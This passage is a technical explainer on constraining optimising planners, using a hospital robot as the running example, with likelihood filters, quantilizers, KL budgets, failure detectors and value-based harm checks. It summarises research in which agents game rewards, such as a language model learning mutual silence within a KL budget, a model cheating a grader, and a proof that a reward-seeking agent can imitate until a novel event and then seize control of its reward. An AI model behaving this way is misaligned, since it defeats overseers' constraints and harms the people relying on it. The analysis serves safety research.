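For the hospital corridor, the builder would have to verify a different fallback, such as turning into a side room. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, stretchers approach at up to 3 metres per second, and the nearest room is d metres away in the stretcher's direction. The robot needs d seconds to reach the room, and the stretcher covers up to 3d metres while it does, so the robot must detect the stretcher from at least 4d metres away. With sensors that reach 12 metres, the fallback works only within 3 metres of a room, or less once turning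 time is included. Farther from a room, the robot would need better sensors, a higher speed or another route, even if porters routinely take every action it proposes.

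## What happens when an optimiser chooses among the allowed actions

Porters reverse the robot in only 1.5% of corridor decisions, so even a risky way of reversing causes few accidents when they steer. A planner that prefers reversing can do it at every opportunity, because a filter with ε = 0.01 allows it. The threshold still limits the added harm, but only under conditions that a learned policy may not meet.

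### The 1/ε bound

Let p(a) be the porters' true probability of taking action a in the current state, and let c(a) be the expected harm from that action, such as the chance that it injures someone. The porters' own expected harm is

H = the sum of p(a) × c(a) over all actions.

If no c(a) is negative, no single term can exceed the sum, so p(a) × c(a) ≤ H. If every allowed action also has p(a) ≥ ε, then for each of them

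c(a) ≤ H/p(a) ≤ H/ε.

For any policy that chooses only among allowed actions, the expected harm in one step is an average of values that all obey this limit, so it is at most 1/ε times the porters' expected harm.

Suppose the porters cause an injury in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. With ε = 0.01, the filtered robot causes an injury in at most 1 of every 1,000. It reaches that limit if all the harm comes from one action that the porters take 1% of the time and the planner always takes. In that case, on trips of 50 decisions, the injury rate would rise from about one in 2,000 trips to about one in 20.

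A relative threshold τ gives a factor of 1/(τ × the probability of the most likely action). With τ = 0.1, the factor is 14 in the corridor, but 2,000 when the robot chooses among 200 equally likely headings.

The proof fails if the builder lets benefits cancel harms. Suppose slowing down has a harm of −0.03 because it prevents accidents, and reversing has a harm of 0.4. The porters slow down with probability 0.2 and reverse with probability 0.015, so their average harm is 0.2 × (−0.03) + 0.015 × 0.4 = 0, but a robot that always reverses has an expected harm of 0.4.

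The robot also has to base its choices on the same information as the porters. If the porters continue only when nobody is stepping out, continuing never hurts anyone while they are steering. A robot that can't recognise the person and always continues is on a collision course in 3 of every 1,000 moments. The porters' rate is zero, so no multiple of it can bound the robot's rate.

Finally, p(a) is the porters' true probability, but the filter uses an estimate. In the calibration example, porters took actions with estimates between 0.01 and 0.02 only 0.4% of the time. If an action's true probability is 0.004, the factor is 250 instead of 100. If the model assigns 0.01 or more to something porters never do, as it does for the robot at the top of the unfamiliar staircase, there is no bound, because that action contributes nothing to H however dangerous it is.

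### Several steps

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities and the probabilities of how the surroundings respond. The response probabilities don't depend on who is steering, so they cancel when we divide the robot's probability for a trajectory by the porters'. The ratio of action probabilities at each step is at most 1/ε, so over T steps the ratio for the whole trajectory can reach (1/ε)^T.

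Suppose porters use the robot's bumper to nudge a parked bed aside in 1% of decisions, independently each time. One nudge is harmless, but three in a row push the bed against a fire door. Porters do this once in a million sequences of three decisions. A planner whose objective rewards the extra room does it every time, which is a million times as often, and the filter allows each nudge. Over 50 such steps the factor is 10^100, so the filter sets no practical limit on how much more often the planner produces a sequence than porters do.

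### Sampling from the best actions

A *quantilizer* limits the amplification directly instead of setting a minimum probability. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which her research institute, MIRI, described in *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under the reference policy reaches a fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q.

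Dividing the remaining probabilities by q makes them sum to one and makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

In the corridor example, the estimated rewards were 12 for the ward (a wild guess), 9 for slowing down, 8 for continuing, 5 for waiting and 2 for reversing.

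| q | Probability of entering the ward | Multiple of the porters' rate | Average estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 7.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 | 8.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 100 | 10.50 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 200 | 12.00 |

A builder who watches only the last column will keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

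In this example, a likelihood filter with ε = 0.01 does better than any of these quantilizers because it removes the ward, and the planner then slows down. If reversing had the highest estimate, the filtered planner would reverse every time, 67 times as often as the porters, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would reverse in 15% of decisions. A builder can combine the two by filtering first and quantilizing the remaining actions. Because the filter removes only the ward's 0.5%, the combined planner with q = 0.1 could take an action at most about 10.05 times as often as the porters, compared with 10 times without the filter.

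The difference is greatest for continuous actions. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, points out that each individual action then has probability zero, so a method that always picks one action can suffer unlimited hidden losses. This includes methods that choose the action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. Requiring a minimum probability density doesn't prevent these losses. If the load shifts only at speeds within a very narrow band, porters almost never move at those speeds, but a planner might choose one every time.

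Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal in one sense. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, the result is roughly that you can't do better than quantilize if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy's expected loss is bounded. Carey shows how much this depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. If they might be arbitrarily good but only slightly bad, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If they could be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

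Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor stand-in for the real goal. In a pinball game, an optimiser could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The optimisers gamed the stated reward on all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of the real goal. But pure imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in pinball and in a car-driving task. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

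### Best of N

An easier method is to draw N actions from the reference policy and take the one with the highest estimated reward. The chance that a given action appears among the N is at most N × p(a), so taking the best of ten makes an action at most ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same limit.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling from language models when a learned safety filter first removes some of the samples. It separates *contamination*, the unsafe share of what passes the filter, from *amplification*, the increase in that share when the program picks the sample with the highest reward. Keeping the final policy close to the filtered reference distribution limits amplification but can't remove contamination.

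Suppose reversing at night backs the robot into parked beds, but the reference policy gives it a probability of 0.015 and the planner rates it highest. The filter removes only the ward action, so reversing makes up 0.015/0.995, or 1.5%, of the filtered samples. The planner chooses reversing 14% of the time when it picks the best of 10 filtered samples, and 78% of the time when it picks the best of 100. Using more compute to draw more samples therefore makes the robot less safe here, although the filter hasn't changed.

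### Choosing whole trips

A quantilizer can also rank complete trips. If it samples from the best 10% of trips, no trip becomes more than ten times as likely, whether it lasts five steps or 500. A program that samples from the best 10% of actions at each step can make a trip of T steps up to 10^T times as likely. To stay within a factor of ten over 50 steps, it could discard only the worst 4.5% of probability at each step, so it would behave much like the porters.

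In the bed example, porters make all three nudges once in a million sequences. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks whole three-step sequences makes them at most once in 100,000 sequences. A planner that takes the highest-scoring allowed action at each step makes them every time.

A builder could approximate the safer version by simulating ten trips under the reference policy and having the robot carry out the best one. The limit then holds only to the extent that the real surroundings respond as the simulated ones did. Ten samples will also rarely include an excellent plan that porters would follow only once in a million trips. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. This can happen when harm depends on what the robot does over many trips together, because the separate factors of ten for each trip multiply.

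### A penalty instead of a limit

Designers who train a policy for reward often keep it near a reference policy with a *KL penalty*. They subtract a multiple of the divergence KL(acting policy‖reference policy) from the reward, or set a maximum for it. This divergence averages the log ratio over the acting policy's choices, so it can stay small even when the ratio is large for an action the policy takes only occasionally. A robot that enters the ward 10% of the time and otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as the porters has a divergence of only 0.21 nats, although it enters 20 times as often as they do. If it always entered, the divergence would be 5.3 nats. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places KL and the quantilizer's cap in one family of distances, and says that only a limit on the largest ratio prevents some actions from becoming far more likely than under the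 base policy. The clipped policies in *Conformal Policy Control* also limit ratios.

A further problem arises when the reference policy is an imitator. Training makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, and the penalty limits KL(acting policy‖imitator). Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that keeping both small does not limit KL(acting policy‖demonstrator), which is the divergence that matters. Suppose porters never enter the ward, the imitator enters with probability 0.005, and the acting policy copies the imitator exactly. The first divergence is about 0.005 and the second is zero, but the third is infinite because the acting policy sometimes enters the ward and the porters never do.

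### Why an imitator leaves room for untried behaviour

Cohen and colleagues then prove that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this gap. Their imitator uses an ideal method called Solomonoff induction. It includes every model of the demonstrator that a computer program could express, and halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it receives data on the demonstrator's behaviour. The agent tries to maximise reward under a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over its remaining lifetime.

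The proof turns on an event that has never happened before, such as the first fire in the hospital.

1. Take any program that fits the porters' recorded actions. Write a variant that behaves identically until the first fire and from then on pursues reward almost perfectly.
2. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to reach, plus a fixed amount of code for searching through possible policies.
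3. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, because there has been no fire. The recordings therefore can't favour either one, and the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
4. This is true for every program, so when the fire starts, the variants together hold at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ × log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit, and so is the KL divergence. (The published bound is about twice as large, at 1.44 nats per bit.)

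If Δ were 20 bits (about 13.9 nats), an agent with a budget of 14 nats could imitate the porters until the fire, saving its budget, and then pursue reward for the rest of its life. The budget it needs doesn't grow with the length of that life, because it draws on the budget only once, when it switches. The argument holds however careful the porters are, because it concerns what their recordings can rule out.

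More recordings help very little. They make some events familiar, so the simplest new event still to come takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new event in an adult's last month with the simplest new event in a baby's second month.

The result matters for safety if earning near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent capable enough to see that it could earn the most by taking control of its own reward and preventing people from intervening. Such a plan may be complicated to carry out, but "get as much reward as possible" is short to describe, and in the proof a short description keeps the penalty small.

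They also considered limiting the total variation distance, which measures how much probability the policy moves from some actions to others. That would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even with a perfect imitator. A total variation limit of 0.1 would let the robot raise the probability of an action porters never take from 0 to 0.1, whereas any finite KL limit would keep it at 0.

### The silent teacher

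Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation. The original Mixtral model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because a weak one stopped affecting the agent once it found a good strategy, while a strong one prevented it from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and built it into the network. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

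With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, the reference model assigned a high probability to continued silence, so each further empty reply used little of the budget. The agent also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough budget to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it used nearly all of it moving towards mutual silence and partly succeeded.

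GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared transcripts from the original model and the two kinds of agent:

| First v. second | First "better" | First "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model v. 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Original model v. 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. A language model is an imperfect judge, but the gaps are large and the transcripts are clearly worse to read.

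With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy would do in only one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

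Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens while keeping the total divergence budget fixed halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies still stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because a larger part of each conversation came after the switch. A small per-token divergence is therefore poor evidence that behaviour is normal, and Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to watch the total divergence.

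The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent found and amplified silence, a simple behaviour that the reference model had not ruled out. But the theorem needs the behaviour to be simple *because* it maximises reward, and that was not why silence was simple. Mixtral, like every real system, also isn't a Bayesian imitator over all programs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that the model and the training are too weak to show the full failure.

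### From a KL budget to a hard threshold

Neither the theorem nor the experiment involves a filter that checks each action separately, but part of the argument still applies to one. If the reward-seeking policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the imitator gives that policy's whole sequence of actions a probability of at least 2^−Δ. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, so each action below the threshold ε = 0.01 makes it more than 100 times smaller. With Δ = 50 bits, the sequence's probability must be at least 2^−50, or about 9 × 10^−16. Eight actions below the threshold would bring it under 10^−16, so there can be at most seven, however long the sequence is.

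A hard threshold may therefore stop the agent at the switch to new behaviour, if the first unusual actions are improbable enough. This is an advantage over a KL budget, which the agent can use on a single very unlikely action. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any action at the switch will have a probability below 0.01, and once the imitator assigns the new behaviour a high probability, the filter won't block it.

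In another respect, a threshold is weaker than a budget because it doesn't limit the total. Fifty allowed actions can add up to as much as 230 nats, more than eleven times the larger budget in the teacher experiment.

The switch also becomes easier if the reference policy takes earlier actions as input. If the first empty reply had a probability of 0.02, the filter would allow it, and that reply would make the next empty one more likely. A reference policy that ignores earlier actions avoids this, but can cause false alarms when porters wait for a stretcher. More generally, anyone who controls part of the reference policy's input can change the actions' probabilities, and so which actions the filter allows.

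As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. If the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps, every action that passes the threshold has a true probability of at least ε, so the one-step bound of 1/ε holds again. They accept that the constraint could hold back a system that might otherwise outperform its demonstrators.

### Replies and later tests

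Cohen and colleagues' paper, presented at a peer-reviewed conference in July 2025, still states that all cutting-edge language models are trained with this kind of KL regularisation. That is no longer true, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty.

A KL penalty can prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in its grading, but it may do so by preventing most learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a small language model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. Without a penalty, the rate of cheating reached 49.8%. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before this training. A strict likelihood filter could also prevent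 improvement if useful new actions are as rare in the recordings as harmful ones.

Correcting the reward may reduce the need for a constraint. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to give cautious estimates for unfamiliar answers. The KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained on the ordinary model, but the policy trained on the cautious model did better without the penalty. For the hospital robot, this would mean replacing the ward's unreliable estimate of 12 with a low one until there are more records. The planner would then be less likely to choose an unsafe action that the filter allows.

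Readers replying online to Cohen and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a rule based on what people would do stops being useful when the machine has to do something people can't. One commenter answered that imitation isn't obviously more limited than reward, because past rewards don't always extend to new situations either. Another thought rewards extend further than behaviour does, because we can recognise a won chess game, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if some of the steps along the way look strange.

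A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail, and suggested checking behaviour at several scales. A program could score each token and a summary of the whole conversation. For the robot, the summary might be "waited in front of the fire exit for five minutes", which would be improbable even if no single wait was. The commenter cautioned that someone would first have to test whether strange behaviour with a low KL divergence gets an improbable summary.

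## Testing the filter on unsafe behaviour and adding checks for harm

Before relying on a likelihood filter near patients, the builder needs to know how many unsafe actions it lets through. If the porters were working safely, the held-out recordings used to set the threshold contain no unsafe actions, so the builder can use them only to measure how often the filter blocks safe actions. On those recordings, a filter that blocked 2% of all actions at random would do as well as a useful filter that blocked 2% of safe actions, but it would miss 98% of unsafe ones.

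Recordings that do contain unsafe actions can make the filter less safe. If porters usually take the blind corner at full speed, a builder who treats every held-out action as safe will count an error each time the filter blocks that action. Tuning the threshold to reduce those errors then makes the filter allow full speed at the corner.

Published guarantees for failure detectors have the same gap. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how often their detector raises an alarm during a successful run. They explain that a similar limit on missed failures would require examples of failure, which they chose not to assume were available.

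### Circular evaluation

Suppose an evaluator defines a violation as any action with a reference probability below 0.01, then tests a route planner with and without a filter that uses the same rule. Without the filter, the planner cuts through the ward in 300 of 1,000 decisions, so the violation rate is 30%. With the filter, the rate is zero. This confirms only that the filter runs as written, because the rate would also be zero if cutting through the ward were safe, or if the planner now drove round the blind corner at full speed 300 more times.

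Scoring the run with a second reference policy trained on the same recordings doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator may count some violations, but most will be near-threshold actions on which the two policies happen to differ. If the recordings contain no staircases, neither policy has any information about them.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is partly circular in this way. The system turns a language model's past mistakes into executable rules that reject certain actions. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, one rule stops the model from focusing on the object under test before the thermometer, a mistake that can end the episode. With the rules in force, the share of episodes containing a violation fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. But the researchers counted violations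 with the same generated rules that controlled the model, so most of the drop was automatic.

When the study's model only read the rules in its prompt, it still broke them in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes, so stating the rules wasn't enough to make the model follow them. When the program enforced the rules, the environments' own task scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points. Those scores don't depend on the generated rules, so the gains are independent evidence that the rules helped the model finish its tasks, but they don't show that the rejected actions were harmful.

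Zhao and colleagues also replay each candidate rule on logged runs before using it. In an early WebShop experiment, they generated rules from failed runs alone, and those rules wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of successful runs. They could not have detected these false blocks from the failed runs alone, and testing a filter only on successful runs would likewise not show which unsafe actions it misses.

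### A test with independent labels

A sound test needs a set of actions that someone has labelled as safe or unsafe without seeing the filter's scores. The labels can come from written rules, simulated outcomes, or people who know the hazards. The filter needs only a state and a proposed action, so the builder can test dangerous actions in recorded or simulated states without the robot carrying them out.

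The set should include cases in which probability and danger point in different directions:

| Case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but unsafe | Continuing at full speed towards the blind corner | forbidden |
| Rare but harmless | Passing a parked bed on the unusual side | allowed |
| Safe emergency action | Braking hard when a person steps out | allowed |
| New state | Continuing at the top of an unfamiliar staircase | forbidden, or handed to a person |

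For a robot controlled by text, the unsafe commands in the test must also be fluent. "Continue to the lift at full speed" is an ordinary sentence even when a patient is standing in front of the lift, while "contnue slowly" is harmless but misspelled. If every unsafe command is garbled, the filter may reject them all for their spelling, and the test will overstate how well the filter detects danger.

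The builder then calculates two error rates:

- false-block rate = safe actions blocked / all safe actions
- miss rate = unsafe actions allowed / all unsafe actions

Both rates need a breakdown by type of case. Suppose the test contains 100 ward shortcuts and five approaches to the blind corner, and the filter catches every shortcut but none of the approaches. The overall miss rate is only 4.8%, although the filter fails completely at the corner.

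The test should also include actions that the current planner proposes while the filter is running, because an optimiser can shift towards unsafe actions that the filter allows. A final test should simulate whole trips, because correctly blocking an action can still lead to a collision if the robot's fallback is to stop in front of a stretcher.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose the planner proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. The filter has a false-block rate of 2% and catches half of the unsafe actions:

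| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Allowed | 9,780 | 10 | 9,790 |
| Total | 9,980 | 20 | 10,000 |

Only 10 of the 210 blocked actions, or 4.8%, are unsafe, so a person who reviews every block will look at about 20 safe actions for each unsafe one. With 50 decisions per trip, the 10,000 actions make up 200 trips, so the filter wrongly blocks about one safe action per trip and misses an unsafe action about once in 20 trips.

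The filter classifies 97.9% of the actions correctly. A program that allowed everything would get 99.8% right, because nearly all the actions are safe. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare filters. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe actions caught and the share of safe actions allowed, is 74% for this filter and 50% for the program that allows everything. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, but one kind of error may be worse than the other.

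The proportion of unsafe actions in the test also affects what share of the filter's blocks are correct. If the builder tests 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe actions, the same filter makes 20 false blocks and 500 correct ones, so 96% of its blocks are correct, even though its two error rates haven't changed. To predict what will happen in the hospital, the builder has to apply these rates to the proportion of unsafe actions among those the planner proposes there.

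Twenty unsafe actions are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the filter catches 10 of 20 independent examples, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 27% to 73%. Even if it catches all 20, the miss rate could be as high as 14%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 unsafe actions with no misses, and they must be independent, which near-identical frames of one ward shortcut are not.

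### Do unlikely actions predict failed tasks?

Several robotics studies test whether probability scores and similar measures can predict failed tasks. Researchers label each run as a success or a failure, then check whether a score computed during the run separates the two. These labels don't measure harm. A robot that harmlessly drops a sponge has failed, and delivering medicine on time counts as a success even if the robot ran over a visitor's foot on the way. The studies also mostly score a policy's own actions, whereas a likelihood filter is most useful when another system proposes the actions. They are still a practical way to check whether low probability signals a problem.

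The most direct comparison comes from *SAFE* (2025), which used policies that output robot movements as tokens. It ran them on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long household manipulation tasks, and held out three tasks for testing in each of three random splits. The table shows how often a failed run on an unseen task received a higher failure score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

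| Failure score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log probability of the tokens | 51.6% | 58.0% |
| Negative log probability of the least likely token | 53.8% | 69.4% |
| Distance to the features of successful and failed runs | 69.5% | 84.6% |
| SAFE, small feed-forward network | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| SAFE, small recurrent network | 72.5% | 84.5% |

For OpenVLA, token probabilities were little better than guessing. For both policies, the probability of the least likely token was more informative than the average probability. This would be expected if averaging hides a single improbable part of an action.

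The last three methods had an advantage because they used labelled failures, which token probabilities don't need. *SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's internal features, using successful and failed runs from several tasks. The result therefore supports collecting labelled failures where that is safe, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the features and how much from the labels.

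Keller and colleagues found an even weaker signal in perplexity, which rises as a model's tokens become less probable. Across ten tasks, they measured how consistently higher perplexity went with lower success, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The average was −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.25 over three training runs.

Likelihood did better in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where it measured how unusual the robot's observations were. Their best method uses a flow model to turn each observation into random noise. Familiar observations end up near the centre of the noise distribution, while unfamiliar ones tend to be farther out. The researchers compared methods on four simulated tasks, with and without a sudden camera shift, using two measures of accuracy. The flow method ranked among the best three in 11 of the 16 comparisons and came first in more than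 half.

But the thresholds did not always carry over to new conditions. Xu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, with changes such as a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. When thresholds were calibrated only on successful runs in ordinary conditions, some methods flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating separately for each condition helped, but it requires successful runs in that condition.

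The method also lost accuracy on new tasks in *SAFE*, even after the researchers gave it failed runs as well as successful ones. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, it ranked failed runs above successful ones in 80% of comparisons on familiar tasks and 71% on unseen tasks. The feed-forward version of SAFE fell less, from 81% to 78%.

### Combining several signs of failure

FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when, over a short period, the observations are unfamiliar *and* the policy's proposed actions are widely spread. It therefore ignores unfamiliar observations if the proposed actions are still similar to each other, and a brief spread in the actions if the observations are familiar. The researchers calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

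Over five tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 78%, against 69% for the observation likelihood score from Xu and colleagues. The likelihood score was nearly as accurate as FIPER on the chair-pushing task (92% against 96%) and slightly more accurate on the block-sorting task (67% against 66%), but much less accurate on the task of pushing a T-shaped object into place (55% against 71%). The researchers chose each method's time window and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

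They also tried raising an alarm when either sign appeared. With the threshold type that worked best for FIPER, requiring both signs caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. Accepting either sign caught nearly every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successful runs, so a robot that stopped at each alarm would stop on almost every run.

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine two other signs: how far the policy's internal features are from its training data, and how much successive plans disagree. The plans overlap because the robot replans before finishing each one. They tested two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy and task, and on a larger simulated benchmark.

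Their comparison included a diffusion-loss score, a stand-in for the likelihood of an action. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a detector can find every failure without a false alarm:

| Policy and task | Diffusion loss | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, kitchen | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| X-VLA, stacking a T-shaped object | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| π0.5, blocks | 0.85 | 0.81 |
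| π0.5, mixer | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| X-VLA, average over simulated tasks | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, average over simulated tasks | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The loss did well on some tasks, and with π0.5 it scored higher than the combined detector on two of the six real ones (blocks, and the kitchen by 0.75 to 0.74). But its performance varied more, and it was too slow for real-time use with the 32 samples the researchers took at each step. VLA-FAIL added only 1% to 2% to the time needed to choose an action.

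Neither sign is designed to catch a confident mistake. According to Seligmann and colleagues, VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that ignores an instruction or stops confidently at the wrong time, because the robot's features look normal and its successive plans agree. They warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone around people. The hospital robot approaching the blind corner at full speed would be a confident mistake of this kind.

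### Estimating harm with a value function

A harm check estimates what an action is likely to lead to, regardless of how often porters take it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) developed one for language models in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. It uses a *value*, V, which is the probability that the complete response will be safe if the original model continues from the words written so far. The program allows a token only if V would be at least a chosen threshold, c, once that token is added. It then rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they sum to 1.

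For the robot, V would be the probability that a trip ends without injury if the porters' policy takes over after the proposed action. Suppose the builder sets c = 0.99999, which permits an injury risk of one in 100,000. If continuing at full speed towards the blind corner has a risk of one in 10,000, the check forbids it even though porters do it 70% of the time. If the ward shortcut also fails and the other actions pass, slowing down gets a probability of 0.20/0.295, or 0.68, waiting gets 0.27 and reversing gets 0.05.

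If the values are exact, this filtering can't make the policy less safe on average. Before each decision, V equals the average value of the next actions, weighted by the original policy's probabilities. Removing the lowest-valued actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities can't lower that average, and the same applies at every later decision. As long as some action always passes, the filtered policy also has at least probability c of ending safely after every action it takes.

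Einbinder and colleagues also limit how many safe responses the filter disturbs. The result follows from a short calculation for a single prompt or trip:

1. Let p be the probability that the original policy ends safely, and let q be the probability that V falls below c at some point along the way.
2. When V first falls below c, the probability of still ending safely is less than c. So among the runs in which V falls, at least a share 1 − c end unsafely.
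3. These unsafe runs can't outnumber all unsafe runs, so q(1 − c) ≤ 1 − p.
4. The probability that V falls and the run still ends safely is at most cq, which is at most c(1 − p)/(1 − c).
5. Dividing by p gives the share of safe runs that the filter would disturb:

share of safe runs disturbed ≤ (c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − p)/p).

When the risks are small, this limit is roughly the original policy's risk divided by the risk the filter permits. If porters injure someone on one trip in 100,000 and the permitted risk is one in 1,000, the filter disturbs at most about 1% of safe trips. If the filter permits less risk than the porters already take, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. A builder who wants the robot to be safer than the porters therefore has to measure how often the filter intervenes.

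### What a learned value depends on

Nobody knows the true value, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to predict it from the language model's internal features. An error in this network can let an unsafe token through, and the proof of improved safety no longer applies. They use a conformal method to calibrate c on held-out safe responses, which restores the limit on how many safe responses the filter disturbs. This calibration doesn't limit how many unsafe responses the filter misses, so the filter also needs a test on labelled unsafe behaviour.

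In one experiment on three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84%, 76% and 86% to 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%. A competing method that reweights every token by its value reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. However, the settings for these results allowed the filter to intervene in up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses. Replacing a token may do little damage to a chatbot's answer, but a robot that changed course on most safe trips would be hard to use.

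The evaluation is also circular, though less severely, because the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, provided the safety labels for training the value network and later judged whether the filtered responses were harmless. If it labels some dangerous advice as harmless, the network can learn the mistake and the evaluation will not reveal it. Labels from people, or from a judge with different weaknesses, would give stronger evidence.

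The published program always chooses an action. It draws a fixed number of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none passes. This is sensible when every option carries some risk. If a person steps out in front of the robot, braking hard might have a 1% risk of spilling its load onto someone, while continuing has a 50% risk of injury. Both risks exceed a limit of one in 100,000, but the robot should still brake.

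### Estimating harm from known unsafe states

A builder can also list the states the robot must never reach, such as contact with a person or being in the ward without permission, and estimate how likely each action is to lead to one. In reinforcement learning, a *probabilistic shield* blocks an action when this risk exceeds a limit. A cautious version calculates the risk using the worst outcome probabilities consistent with the recordings.

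The program gives every unsafe state a risk of 1. It then works backwards, computing

risk of a in s = the largest value of Σ P(s′|s,a) × (lowest risk of any action in s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P can be any set of outcome probabilities that the data don't rule out. This lets the shield reject an action that seems harmless now but leads to a place with no safe way out.

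If none of the 1,000 recorded decisions in the corridor led to a collision at the next step, the 95% upper bound on each action's collision risk depends on how often porters tried it: 0.4% for continuing (700 records), 1.5% for slowing down (200), 3.7% for waiting (80) and 18% for reversing (15). A shield with a 2% limit would therefore allow only continuing and slowing down. With so little data, the shield forbids rare actions much as a likelihood filter does.

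The shield and a likelihood filter respond differently to more data. If 100,000 decisions contain 1,500 reversals and still no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate for reversing falls to 0.2% and the shield allows it. A likelihood filter gives the same answer as before because reversing is still 1.5% of decisions. The shield still blocks the ward shortcut, however many recordings are added, because its list of unsafe states rules out entering without permission.

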